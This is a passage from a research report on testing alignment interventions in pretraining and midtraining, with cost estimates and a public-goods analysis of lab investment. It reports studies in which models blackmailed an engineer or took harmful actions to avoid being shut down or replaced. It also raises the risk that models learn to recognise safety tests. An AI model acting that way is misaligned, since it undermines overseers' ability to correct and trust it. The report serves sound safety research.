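The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, that larger models just learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones, and aren't reverting to their pretraining behavior. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models on different text, give them the same safety training until they behave alike, and then fine-tune both on the same neutral text. If models do revert, the two should start to behave differently again. Ji and colleagues also compared only three model sizes from one family, and they leave measuring how strongly the effect depends on size to later work.

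The amount of post-training also matters. The alignment pretraining study used very little, and a commercial recipe with a lot of reinforcement learning could have a far stronger influence. Researchers could test part of this at small scale by making post-training ten times as long, which would add only about 10 percent to the cost of each run. But a small model may be unable to learn the hard tasks on which large models spend most of their reinforcement learning, so lengthening a simple recipe doesn't fully reproduce a modern one.

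### Extending a trend to a larger model

With results at several sizes, researchers can fit a curve and extend it. For capability, Magnusson and colleagues use two curves in sequence. One predicts loss from compute:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other is an S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy. The fit consists of choosing A, α and E so that the curve passes as close as possible to the measured points. Three constants can usually match three sizes exactly, which leaves nothing to test the curve with, so a fourth size is very useful. Researchers can fit the curve to the three smaller models and see how well it predicts the largest.

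In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of curve fitting, and none led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small model size with the same compute. A fitted curve can in principle show that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at a single size cannot. The curves often crossed, but it was difficult to tell real crossings from noise.

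The natural quantity to fit in a safety experiment is the gap between two arms. Both arms should have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters at every size, and each point needs a standard error. Suppose that an intervention reduces misaligned choices by 30 percentage points in models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, by 25 points at 10²¹ and by 20 points at 10²². At 20 tokens per parameter, the models have about 0.9, 2.9 and 9 billion parameters. One planner fits a straight line, in which the benefit falls by 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while another assumes that it falls by about 18 percent each time.

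| Training compute (FLOP) | Measured benefit (points) | Straight line | Constant proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10²¹ | 25 | 25 | 24.5 |
| 10²² | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10²⁴ | not measured | 10 | 13.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | not measured | −3.5 | 7.7 |

The two curves never differ by more than half a point over the measured range, probably far less than the noise between seeds. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, the line predicts that the intervention makes the model slightly worse, while the other curve predicts that it still reduces misaligned choices by nearly 8 points. A developer would reject the intervention in the first case and probably adopt it in the second.

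A somewhat larger experiment would not settle the matter. At 10²⁴ FLOP the predictions differ by 3.3 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points, as in the earlier illustration, each arm would need about seven seeds for that difference to reach two standard errors. At the chip speed of the published study, each run would cost about $2.4 million in chip rental, so the fourteen runs would cost more than $30 million. Even this estimate is optimistic because it treats both curves as exact, although they were fitted to noisy points. It is better to report the range of predictions from all the curves that fit about equally well than to pick the one with the smallest error.

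### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Another way to save compute is to predict the outcome from the training text before training anything. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions with more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each question, the forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will clearly increase one kind of failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The correct answers come from testing the models on multiple-choice items, each with one misaligned option.

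The best forecaster uses a simple regression, fitted on 12 weaker models, to turn four numbers into a probability. The first is a language model's rating, based on samples of the dataset, of how consistently the dataset pushes towards the failure in question. The second is the highest such rating for any failure, which serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the dataset is. The third is how often the failure in question appeared in earlier experiments, and the fourth is how often the model to be fine-tuned already picks the misaligned option.

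Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and on datasets it had not seen. When given one case with the failure and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80 percent of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. The failure appeared in about 22 percent of cases, and always forecasting 22 percent would have given an average squared error of about 0.17. The forecaster's error was 0.134, a modest improvement. Leading language models did much worse when asked for a forecast directly, and some did no better than chance.

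Chen and colleagues also gave a language model the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset, but its forecasts were still worse than those of the system that read the data closely. This suggests that a careful reading of the documents is worth doing before any training. It doesn't prove that weaker models are uninformative, since the language model may have used the results badly. The choice of dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did, which is mildly encouraging for using one model to learn about another.

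These results all come from fine-tuning on sets of around 1,000 examples. A pretraining corpus can easily be a million times larger in tokens, and the documents of interest may make up 1 percent of it. Chen and colleagues also found that deleting the examples flagged by their method usually helped on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Building a similar forecaster for pretraining would be expensive because it has to learn from finished experiments. Chen and colleagues needed more than 300 fine-tuning runs for their questions, and the same number of pretraining runs at 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $17 million. For now, forecasting is most useful for choosing which few versions of the data to include as arms of an experiment.

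### When a small run is enough

A small run is enough when every reasonable way of extending its results leads to the same decision. To find out, a planner can check the following:

- The control arm shows the behaviour clearly above chance at every size in the experiment.
- The gap between arms has the same sign at three or more sizes, over at least a hundredfold range of compute, and exceeds two standard errors at each.
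- The sign stays the same at a second learning rate and after several times as much post-training.
- Every curve that fits the gaps about equally well recommends the same choice at the size of the intended model.

The hundredfold range and the two standard errors are judgement calls. Adding models of 1.7 and 0.4 billion parameters to an experiment at 6.9 billion, with the text reduced in proportion, covers a 256-fold range of training compute and raises the cost of training by only 7 percent. The alignment pretraining study has a very large gap but only one model size, so it fails this rule. Fairly inexpensive runs at smaller sizes could fix that, provided the smaller models show the behaviour at all. The invented intervention in the table fails because one of its two curves ends below zero.

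The rule's weakest assumption is that a large model shows the same behaviour as a small one for the same reason. A small model may choose the aligned option because its training documents contained many similar sentences, while a much larger model might choose it because it recognises the question as a test. Scores could still follow a smooth curve through every model size in the experiment and beyond, without showing where the reason changed. This matters little when the experiment measures factual knowledge, but it matters a great deal for strategic deception, where a large run may be the only informative one.

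## Whether adding data late can replace a full run

Besides shrinking the model, researchers can make an experiment cheaper by taking an existing base model and adding the new documents late, either during midtraining or in a short stage of continued pretraining after it. Synthetic document fine-tuning is much the same method. A late addition costs a small fraction of a full run, so researchers can try it on models far larger than they could afford to pretrain. It is unclear whether it gives the same results as a full run. In the one study that ran the same documents both ways, the results agreed for aligned documents but not for misaligned ones. Laboratories that have tried late additions on larger models also report quite different results.

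### What the full runs found

Tice and colleagues tested the models from their four full runs (unfiltered, filtered, with aligned documents added, and with misaligned documents added) on scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. In each scenario, the misaligned option would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid a shutdown or gain resources.

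Other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles. The held-back scenarios came from a textbook. The eight phrasings of each question came from four wordings, each with the options in both orders because small models tend to choose an option based on its position.

The filter was deliberately broad. It deleted any document that named an AI company, a safety organisation or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "deceives". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, including a lot of harmless material.

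The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for these models and for the late versions discussed below. The last two columns show results for finished assistants on the article questions. The system prompt is an instruction, placed before the conversation, to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, with system prompt |
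|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
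| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

In the base models, filtering and aligned documents both helped on the textbook questions too. After post-training, the filter's advantage fell from 14 points to 4, while the aligned documents' advantage fell from 36 to 22. The aligned model became slightly worse in post-training. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training covered toxic or dangerous requests, while the documents covered deception and power-seeking.

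The finished 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, another open model, chose the misaligned option 15 percent of the time without any of these documents, and its predecessor did so 17 percent of the time. Both are better models overall, and Olmo 3 also went through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. So the documents brought a fairly weak assistant to about the level that Olmo reached by other means, and they may add less to a model that already does well.

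The safety that the documents provided survived some kinds of further training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants on 1.9 million harmless conversations, made up of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, the rates of misaligned choices barely changed. They found no sign of the return to pretrained behaviour that the elasticity theory predicts. But when they fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and the aligned model was no more resistant than the others.

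### The same documents at the end of training

Tice and colleagues built both late versions from the unfiltered model. In one, they spread 500 million tokens of synthetic documents through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the other, they completed midtraining as usual and then trained on another 1 billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. The full run used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, eleven times as many as either late version.

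After continued pretraining on aligned documents, the base model chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time, a larger effect than the full run had on its base model. Post-training removed this lead, and the resulting assistant chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the full run. If scores vary between seeds by 3 points, as in the earlier illustration, this gap is about half a standard error. With the system prompt, the two were level.

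These figures support adding data late, but the two models may have ended up level only because post-training stopped when it did. Misaligned choices rose by 14 points during post-training in the model with late documents and by 4 points in the model trained on them throughout, so longer post-training could separate the two. Alternatively, post-training may pull all models towards a middle value, since it also brought the model with late misaligned documents down from 74 to 46 percent. Evaluating checkpoints during a much longer post-training run would show which explanation is right.

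Adding aligned documents only in midtraining gave about half the benefit of the full run without the system prompt and about four fifths with it. Lateness alone can't explain this shortfall, because continued pretraining comes even later and worked better. The documents made up 1 percent of the text in midtraining and half of it in continued pretraining. The learning rate also falls to zero over midtraining, so documents near its end change the model very little, whereas continued pretraining starts again at a high rate. To find out whether timing matters, a planner would have to keep the share of aligned documents and the learning rate the same in both stages.

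Late addition may also harm general ability less. Both late versions lost about 2 points on average, compared with 4 for the full run with aligned documents.

### What it saves

The arithmetic for a full run also applies to a late stage. Training 6.9 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 36 H100-hours at the chip speed used earlier. Midtraining on 50 billion tokens takes about 1,800 H100-hours. Post-training adds roughly 200 H100-hours to either total. The table uses a price of $2.74 per H100-hour and the batch price for synthetic text.

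| Where the aligned documents go | H100-hours, with post-training | Chip cost | Synthetic text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 20,000 | $55,000 | $27,500 | $82,500 |
| Midtraining only | 2,000 | $5,500 | $2,500 | $8,000 |
| Continued pretraining | 240 | $650 | $2,500 | $3,150 |

The chip budget for one full run would cover about 85 arms of continued pretraining. At that price, the documents cost more than the computing, and possibly more than necessary. In the midtraining versions, the rate of misaligned choices reached roughly its final level early in the stage, so Tice and colleagues suspect that far fewer than 500 million tokens would have been enough.

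The saving depends on having a suitable base model, and preferably some of its midtraining text to repeat. As with repeated post-training, doing many late runs from one base model doesn't measure how much results vary because of chance in pretraining.

### Tests on larger models

The alignment pretraining study left open whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning, and its models were too small for long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested both in March 2026, starting from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, from the collection that Tice and colleagues had released, with no other text mixed in. Another was trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning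 and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

On the original two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than those between the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

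The order did not hold on seven chat tests, on topics including deception, sabotage of oversight, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's written rules. On five of them, training on aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. Aligned documents led to better scores on blackmail, and misaligned ones on a set of difficult ethical trade-offs in fields such as health and law. On all seven tests, both models scored at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of document. In agentic tests, where the model acts over several steps with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

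OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, so that the model learns good behaviour more easily from later training. This would fit the odd result of the earlier full runs, where the assistant that had read misaligned documents throughout did better than the unfiltered one. OpenAI also raises the more worrying possibility that the documents may teach a model to recognise safety tests, because they describe similar situations.

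Anthropic came to a more favourable view using different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It proposes that because safety training had consisted mostly of chat, the model in an agentic setting fell back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

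They therefore trained base models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They then gave the models a small amount of ordinary chat training. In the best result, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. A corpus of just over 300 million tokens lowered it from above 60 to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million. None of the stories was about blackmail, and the base models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario. This improvement is therefore harder to attribute to familiarity with the test than one on questions that each have thousands of matching documents.

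To see whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. One had only generic fine-tuning, one had the constitution documents and the same fine-tuning, and two had the documents with more specialised fine-tuning. The advantage from the documents lasted to the end of the training. However, the training environments targeted harmlessness, which pushes the model in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show that the advantage would survive long training on tasks that reward a model only for succeeding.

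Documents may also change what a model learns from later examples, in which case testing only the base model would miss much of their value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed pro-American political positions.

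They used the same two steps on a more serious problem, with documents that discuss why a model should accept being replaced. In scenarios where a company's email agent learns that it will be replaced, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these reductions. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, the stronger of the two comparison methods, left rates of 48 and 14 percent. The two-step method's advantage over it shrank with more fine-tuning, and in Qwen3-32B it disappeared at the largest amounts, where both methods left rates near zero. Li and colleagues accept that their method may add little after a lot of reasoning training, though a harder test might still show a difference.

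Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. Its interpretability team wrote a list of desirable traits, generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers in which Gemini shows them, and trained checkpoints of the model on these documents. The team then fine-tuned on conversations that display the traits. It used four tests that differed from the training data. In one, Gemini acts as a therapist and a simulated client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to get Gemini to violate a trait. The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations, with little change in general ability.

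Google DeepMind describes many weeks of midtraining work that produced no positive result and often severely reduced the models' abilities. Early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team suspects that some documents gave a confusing training signal, such as the many in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises Gemini was right. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, as did rewriting each document after a harsh review. These are informed guesses, because the team changed several things at once and did not test most of them separately. The team also used the auditing test to guide its improvements, which makes that test weaker evidence than the others.

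### Why the results differ

| Test | Documents | Synthetic tokens | Model | Later training | Evaluation and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, continued pretraining | Scenarios with an aligned AI | 500 million | 6.9 billion parameters | Fine-tuning and preference training | Two-option questions: misaligned choices 15 percent, against 35 without documents |
| OpenAI | Scenarios from the same collection | 340 million | Similar in size to o4-mini | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, no safety training | Clear effect on two-option questions, mixed in chat, none on average in agentic tests |
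| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | Over 300 million | Claude models of the Haiku and Sonnet classes | Generic chat; reinforcement learning for harmlessness in one test | Blackmail down from 65 to 19 percent |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a model's written principles | 41 million in the test of scale | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on conversations that follow the principles | Harmful agentic actions down from 68 to 5 and from 54 to 7 percent |
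| Google DeepMind | Texts in which Gemini shows chosen traits | Not published | Gemini 3 Flash checkpoints | Fine-tuning on conversations that show the traits | Improvement on most of four tests |

OpenAI reproduced the original effect on the original questions. On blackmail, the test closest to Anthropic's, its aligned documents worked better than both misaligned documents and no documents. The remaining disagreement is over whether documents improve behaviour broadly, in situations unlike those they describe and after a lot of reinforcement learning. The five experiments differ in too many ways to isolate any of the obvious explanations for it.

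The amount of text is one possible explanation. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic got a large effect from a corpus of about the same size, and Li and colleagues used far less. These comparisons weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because some kinds of document may need more text than others.

The content of the documents is a more promising explanation. Anthropic's texts explain principles and give reasons, while the public collection mostly shows an AI choosing one action over another. Anthropic's experiments with chat data support the idea that reasons matter. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant simply avoided temptation reduced misaligned behaviour from 22 to 15 percent, while similar conversations with more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. However, *Constitutional midtraining content presence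 drives alignment* tested a 394-million-token corpus based on the same constitution on models with 120 billion parameters. It reports that those models blackmailed less than the control, but that their advantage did not persist in settings with pressure or conflict. Good principles in the documents evidently do not guarantee a broad effect.

Results with fiction are also inconsistent. Tice and colleagues tried 880 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and these did much worse than their scenario documents. At Anthropic, 14 million tokens of stories were enough for a marked improvement. The two experiments used stories about different subjects and models of different ability. Tice and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

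Later training differs just as much. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour. The first kind may erase the effect and the second preserve it, but this comparison can't establish that because the two laboratories also used different documents. Documents may instead work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, as the cheese experiment suggests. If so, OpenAI's models had few such examples to learn from, because they had no safety training. That explanation is also incomplete, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail when only generic chat followed.

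The choice of control arm could explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on their documents with training on no such documents. If OpenAI had made only that comparison, it would have found that the model trained on aligned documents did as well or better on every chat test, and substantially better on two, and it might have reported a modest success. The result looked negative because a third model, trained on misaligned documents, did about as well as the one trained on aligned documents. Anthropic's experiment had no comparable arm, so some of its improvement could also come from exposure to the topic. Exposure seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how much blackmail fell and the differences Anthropic found between kinds of document.

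Differences between the tests also make the results harder to compare. OpenAI's models reasoned before answering, while Tice and colleagues asked for a single letter. Agentic tests can mislead because, as Google DeepMind found, training on documents or conversations without tool calls can make a model forget how to use tools. Such a model may pass a test for blackmail by email only because it can no longer send email. A late experiment should therefore check that the model in every arm can still do a harmless version of the task.

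To separate the main explanations, an experiment could train three copies of one base model on different documents: scenarios with an aligned AI, the same scenarios with a misaligned AI, and constitution documents. A fourth copy would get no extra documents. Each of the four would then be trained separately with reinforcement learning for technical success and for harmlessness, producing eight finished models. The documents would cost little, and most of the money would go to reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is a step toward this experiment because it focuses on the interaction between midtraining and post-training. It describes the existing evidence on robustness as mixed.

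### Questions that need an early start

Adding data late can't test the effect of keeping knowledge out of a model. That requires pretraining a model on filtered text, because a finished base model has already been trained on the unwanted documents. Researchers can filter the midtraining text, but the model keeps what it learned from the previous 500 billion tokens. They can also try to suppress the knowledge afterwards, but that is a different intervention and probably a weaker one, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly undid a safeguard of that kind.

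Many late experiments can then reuse one such run. Tice and colleagues added aligned documents to both their filtered and unfiltered models. After continued pretraining and post-training, the filtered model made misaligned choices 11.9 percent of the time and the unfiltered one 15.2 percent. With the system prompt, the filtered model did worse, at 12.4 percent against 9.4 percent. Filtering out discussion of AI therefore had no consistent benefit once aligned documents were added. Each such late comparison takes a few hundred chip-hours once the two base models exist.

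Adding data late also cannot show what happens when a model is trained on the same data early. The clearest example is the misaligned documents. Including them throughout training made the finished assistant better than the unfiltered one, but adding them only at the end made it worse, with about 45 percent misaligned choices against 27 percent for the full run. A group that had run only the cheaper, late-addition version would have concluded that such documents harm the assistant. The difference of 18 or 19 points is probably too large to be chance, but it may not be due to timing alone, because the full run also included eleven times as many of the documents.

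*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies timing more directly. Its models had 1.7 billion parameters and were each trained on 600 billion tokens, which takes about 5,300 H100-hours per run at the chip speed used in this report. The interventions were Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers. One model had them from the start, one after 20 percent of the tokens and one after 60 percent. The two later starters were trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

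The best starting point depended on how the model was used and tested:

- With ordinary sampling, the advantage of starting after 20 or 60 percent of training held for assistants as well as base models. The base model that read only safe text was the least safe.
- After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at 20 percent worked best with ordinary sampling.
- A search method that discards continuations likely to contain the warning marker worked best when the model had seen the marker from the start, including after the fine-tuning on mathematics.
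- Against prompts optimised to break the model's safeguards, the search method was more robust with a start at 20 or 60 percent, and timing made no noticeable difference to ordinary sampling.

Starting early also made it easier to distinguish safe text from harmful text using the model's internal activity. The markers probably worked better with an early start because the model had more time to learn which text deserves a warning. A developer who plans to rely on such markers once the model is in use would therefore underrate them by testing them only in a late stage of training.

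In this study, as in the comparison of insertion points, a model that starts earlier also reads more of the special documents, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate. The study's argument that timing must also matter is that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if more documents helped up to a point and then hurt. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of pretraining, so the results provide little evidence about a final stage of 1 billion.

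Even when a late test can be run, it is unclear whether it overstates or understates the effect of a full run. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about compassion for animals, gives a reason for each. The documents may have a larger effect because the model was trained on them last, or a smaller one because they were not included throughout pretraining. Both could be true, with the effect exaggerated in the base model and weakened only after long post-training.

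### Why Geodesic Research moved to midtraining

Geodesic Research, which carried out the alignment pretraining study, says it is moving away from full pretraining runs for three reasons. Its results suggested that midtraining "can do the job". Adding data late lets it work with larger and more capable open base models. Frontier laboratories also told it that they can adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that requires training a model from scratch.

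The second reason is the strongest. The group now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model that has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them on each token, and is about as capable as o4-mini. By the usual rule, training it on another billion tokens takes about 63 H100-hours, or $170, although models of this type use chips less efficiently than assumed here. Pretraining such a model on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.7 million at the same speed. A group that can afford a few runs at 6.9 billion parameters can therefore choose between controlling all of a weak model's training data and controlling only the last part of a much stronger model's. The stronger model is the better choice for studying deception or sabotage over a long task, which the smaller models could not attempt.

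The first reason has weaker support. In the published results, adding documents only in midtraining gave between half and four fifths of the benefit, while continued pretraining matched the full run. The group also knows that the benefit may not last. It regards long reinforcement learning for capability as perhaps the most important source of misalignment, and plans to put models with different midtraining and early fine-tuning through agentic training of that kind. It argues that Anthropic's experiments did not include training that pushes against alignment and were not described in enough detail for others to repeat.

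The advice from laboratories is a good reason for the move if a group wants to influence their training, but it doesn't show which stage has the larger effect. The move also reduces scientific control. A group that starts from another developer's base model can't choose the model's earlier training data, and it may not know whether that data already contained the test scenarios or documents written for an earlier experiment. Anthropic avoided this problem by using models it had pretrained before publishing its blackmail scenario. An outside group can similarly choose a base model older than its test, or write new scenarios after the model's training data cutoff.

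## Why a single lab spends less than the field would gain

The laboratories that advised Geodesic Research to work on midtraining have the chips to run full pretraining experiments themselves, but they may still run too few. A result about pretraining text helps every developer who can read it, while the developer that ran the experiment pays the full cost. Economists call such a result a public good because one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods, and a model with invented numbers illustrates how this happens.

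### When each lab gains less than the cost

Suppose that five labs want to know whether a change to the pretraining text makes models safer. Each would gain 4 from the answer, in arbitrary units, and the experiment costs 10. A lab that paid alone would lose 6, so none does. Together the five would gain 20, so if each paid 2, each would come out 2 ahead. With n labs that each gain b, and a cost of c, no lab pays alone for a worthwhile experiment whenever

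b < c < n × b

At real prices, the simple public-good argument is more convincing for the largest runs than for medium-sized ones. If the cost of 10 stands for the $24 million needed to run two arms at 1 percent of frontier compute, the gain of 4 is $9.6 million, which seems low for a large lab. The $24 million is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026, so even a small improvement to the business would cover it. One extra arm at full frontier scale would cost about $600 million, or 2.4 percent of that revenue, and a lab could easily judge that it would gain less than it spent.

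### When one lab would gain enough to pay

Now suppose the experiment still costs 10 but each lab would gain 20. Any lab would pay if it were sure the others would not. But each prefers to wait for another lab to pay, because it would then net 20 instead of 10. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Let q be the probability that any one lab declines to pay. A lab that pays gets b − c for certain. A lab that declines gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 labs pays, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If all labs behave alike, these two amounts must be equal. Were paying the better choice, all five would pay, and each would then wish it had declined. Were declining better, nobody would pay, and each would then wish it had. Setting the amounts equal gives

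b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

With five labs, a gain of 20 for each and a cost of 10, the probability q that a given lab declines to pay is the fourth root of one half, or about 0.84. The probability that all five decline is q⁵, or about 42 percent, and the probability that two or more pay for the same experiment is about 18 percent. The labs' expected total net gain in this equilibrium is 50, compared with 90 if exactly one lab always paid.

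| Labs | Gain to each | Cost | Chance that a given lab declines | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 84% | 42% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 56% | 6% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 93% | 70% |

Having more labs makes it slightly more likely that nobody pays for an experiment, even though the total gain is larger. The ratio of the experiment's cost to each lab's own gain matters much more than the number of labs. When each lab gains ten times the cost, the risk that nobody pays nearly disappears.

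The 42 percent figure assumes that the labs are identical and that each decides once, at the same moment and without talking to the others. Real labs can wait to see whether another lab pays, so the failure would often be a delay, with somebody paying only after the next large run has begun. If one lab gains far more than the rest, the others may expect it to pay. An arrangement in which one lab always pays and the other four never do is also stable. The model counts a second experiment as pure waste, but in practice another lab could repeat the experiment with a new seed, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to do.

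The model also assumes that whoever pays publishes the results. If labs can keep their results secret, a lab that doesn't pay learns nothing, so none can free ride. All five then run the same experiment, spending a total of 50 on knowledge that costs 10 to produce. Each is left with 10, the same as its expected gain in the volunteer's dilemma, and universities, governments and smaller developers learn nothing. When each lab gains only 4, secrecy doesn't help, because the experiment still costs more than its result is worth to any one lab.

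### What competition adds

Competition can reduce spending even where free riding is impossible. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked whether rivalry would lead AI companies to neglect the safety, security and social effects of their systems. A company could finish sooner by moving money and staff away from safety. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that does this improves its own expected place and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut their safety work too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the same places as before, with riskier systems.

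A lab might therefore skip a pretraining experiment to save chips for its next model, even if no rival would ever hear about the experiment. In the volunteer's dilemma, one can treat this pressure as a higher cost to the lab that pays. The last row of the table shows the effect of raising that cost from 10 to 15.

The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that it may bring none. A company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research, knows more about customers and faces clearer regulation. That possibility is not very reassuring for pretraining experiments, because building on the leader's research is free riding. Labs have a reason to rush past the experiment when they gain a lot by being first, and to wait for another lab to run it when they gain little.

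Askell and colleagues also distinguish a company's gains from society's. A car with faulty brakes may injure pedestrians who never bought it, and the manufacturer pays for that harm only as far as courts, regulators or customers make it. Suppose the five labs in the earlier example each gain 4 from an experiment that costs 25, and the public gains another 30 from safer models. The total gain of 50 is twice the cost, but the labs would lose 5 even if they shared the bill. Cooperation among labs can't solve that, so a government or donor would have to contribute, or the law would have to make the labs bear more of the harm.

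*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) names five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely: trust between them, a large gain if all cooperate, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a small gain from exploiting the others, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. A lab that runs a large pretraining experiment alone and publishes it risks a large loss, because it spends the whole sum before knowing whether any other lab will share anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries, which benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages. Both papers infer underinvestment from incentives.

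### Why pretraining experiments are easy to put off

So far the argument could apply to almost any safety research. Pretraining adds difficulties of its own, and the first is that repeating an ambiguous experiment costs as much as running it the first time. Suppose a run has an even chance of giving a usable answer. A lab that would gain 20 from the answer can then expect to gain only 10, which just covers the cost, so it has no reason to pay. The five labs together would still expect to gain 50.

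A failed change can also delay a product. An experiment at 1 percent of frontier compute leaves some doubt about whether the change will work at full size. If the change lowers general ability in the main run, the developer may notice only after weeks of training, and must then either release a weaker model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If a week's delay costs $30 million, a tenth of the earlier upper estimate, then a 10 percent chance of losing four weeks has an expected cost of $12 million. This raises the total cost from $24 million to $36 million. In the model, a 50 percent increase in cost raises the chance that nobody pays from 42 to 70 percent. The first developer to adopt the change bears most of this risk, and later ones can learn from its mistakes.

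Midtraining carries much less schedule risk than pretraining because a developer who dislikes the result can return to the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining and repeat only the short stage after it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for testing its documents at this stage. It calls midtraining changes "easier to derisk", meaning that developers can more easily check that they do no damage, and therefore expects wider adoption. It adds that earlier changes may be better at shaping tendencies that last through reinforcement learning. If so, labs that test only during midtraining will miss the better method.

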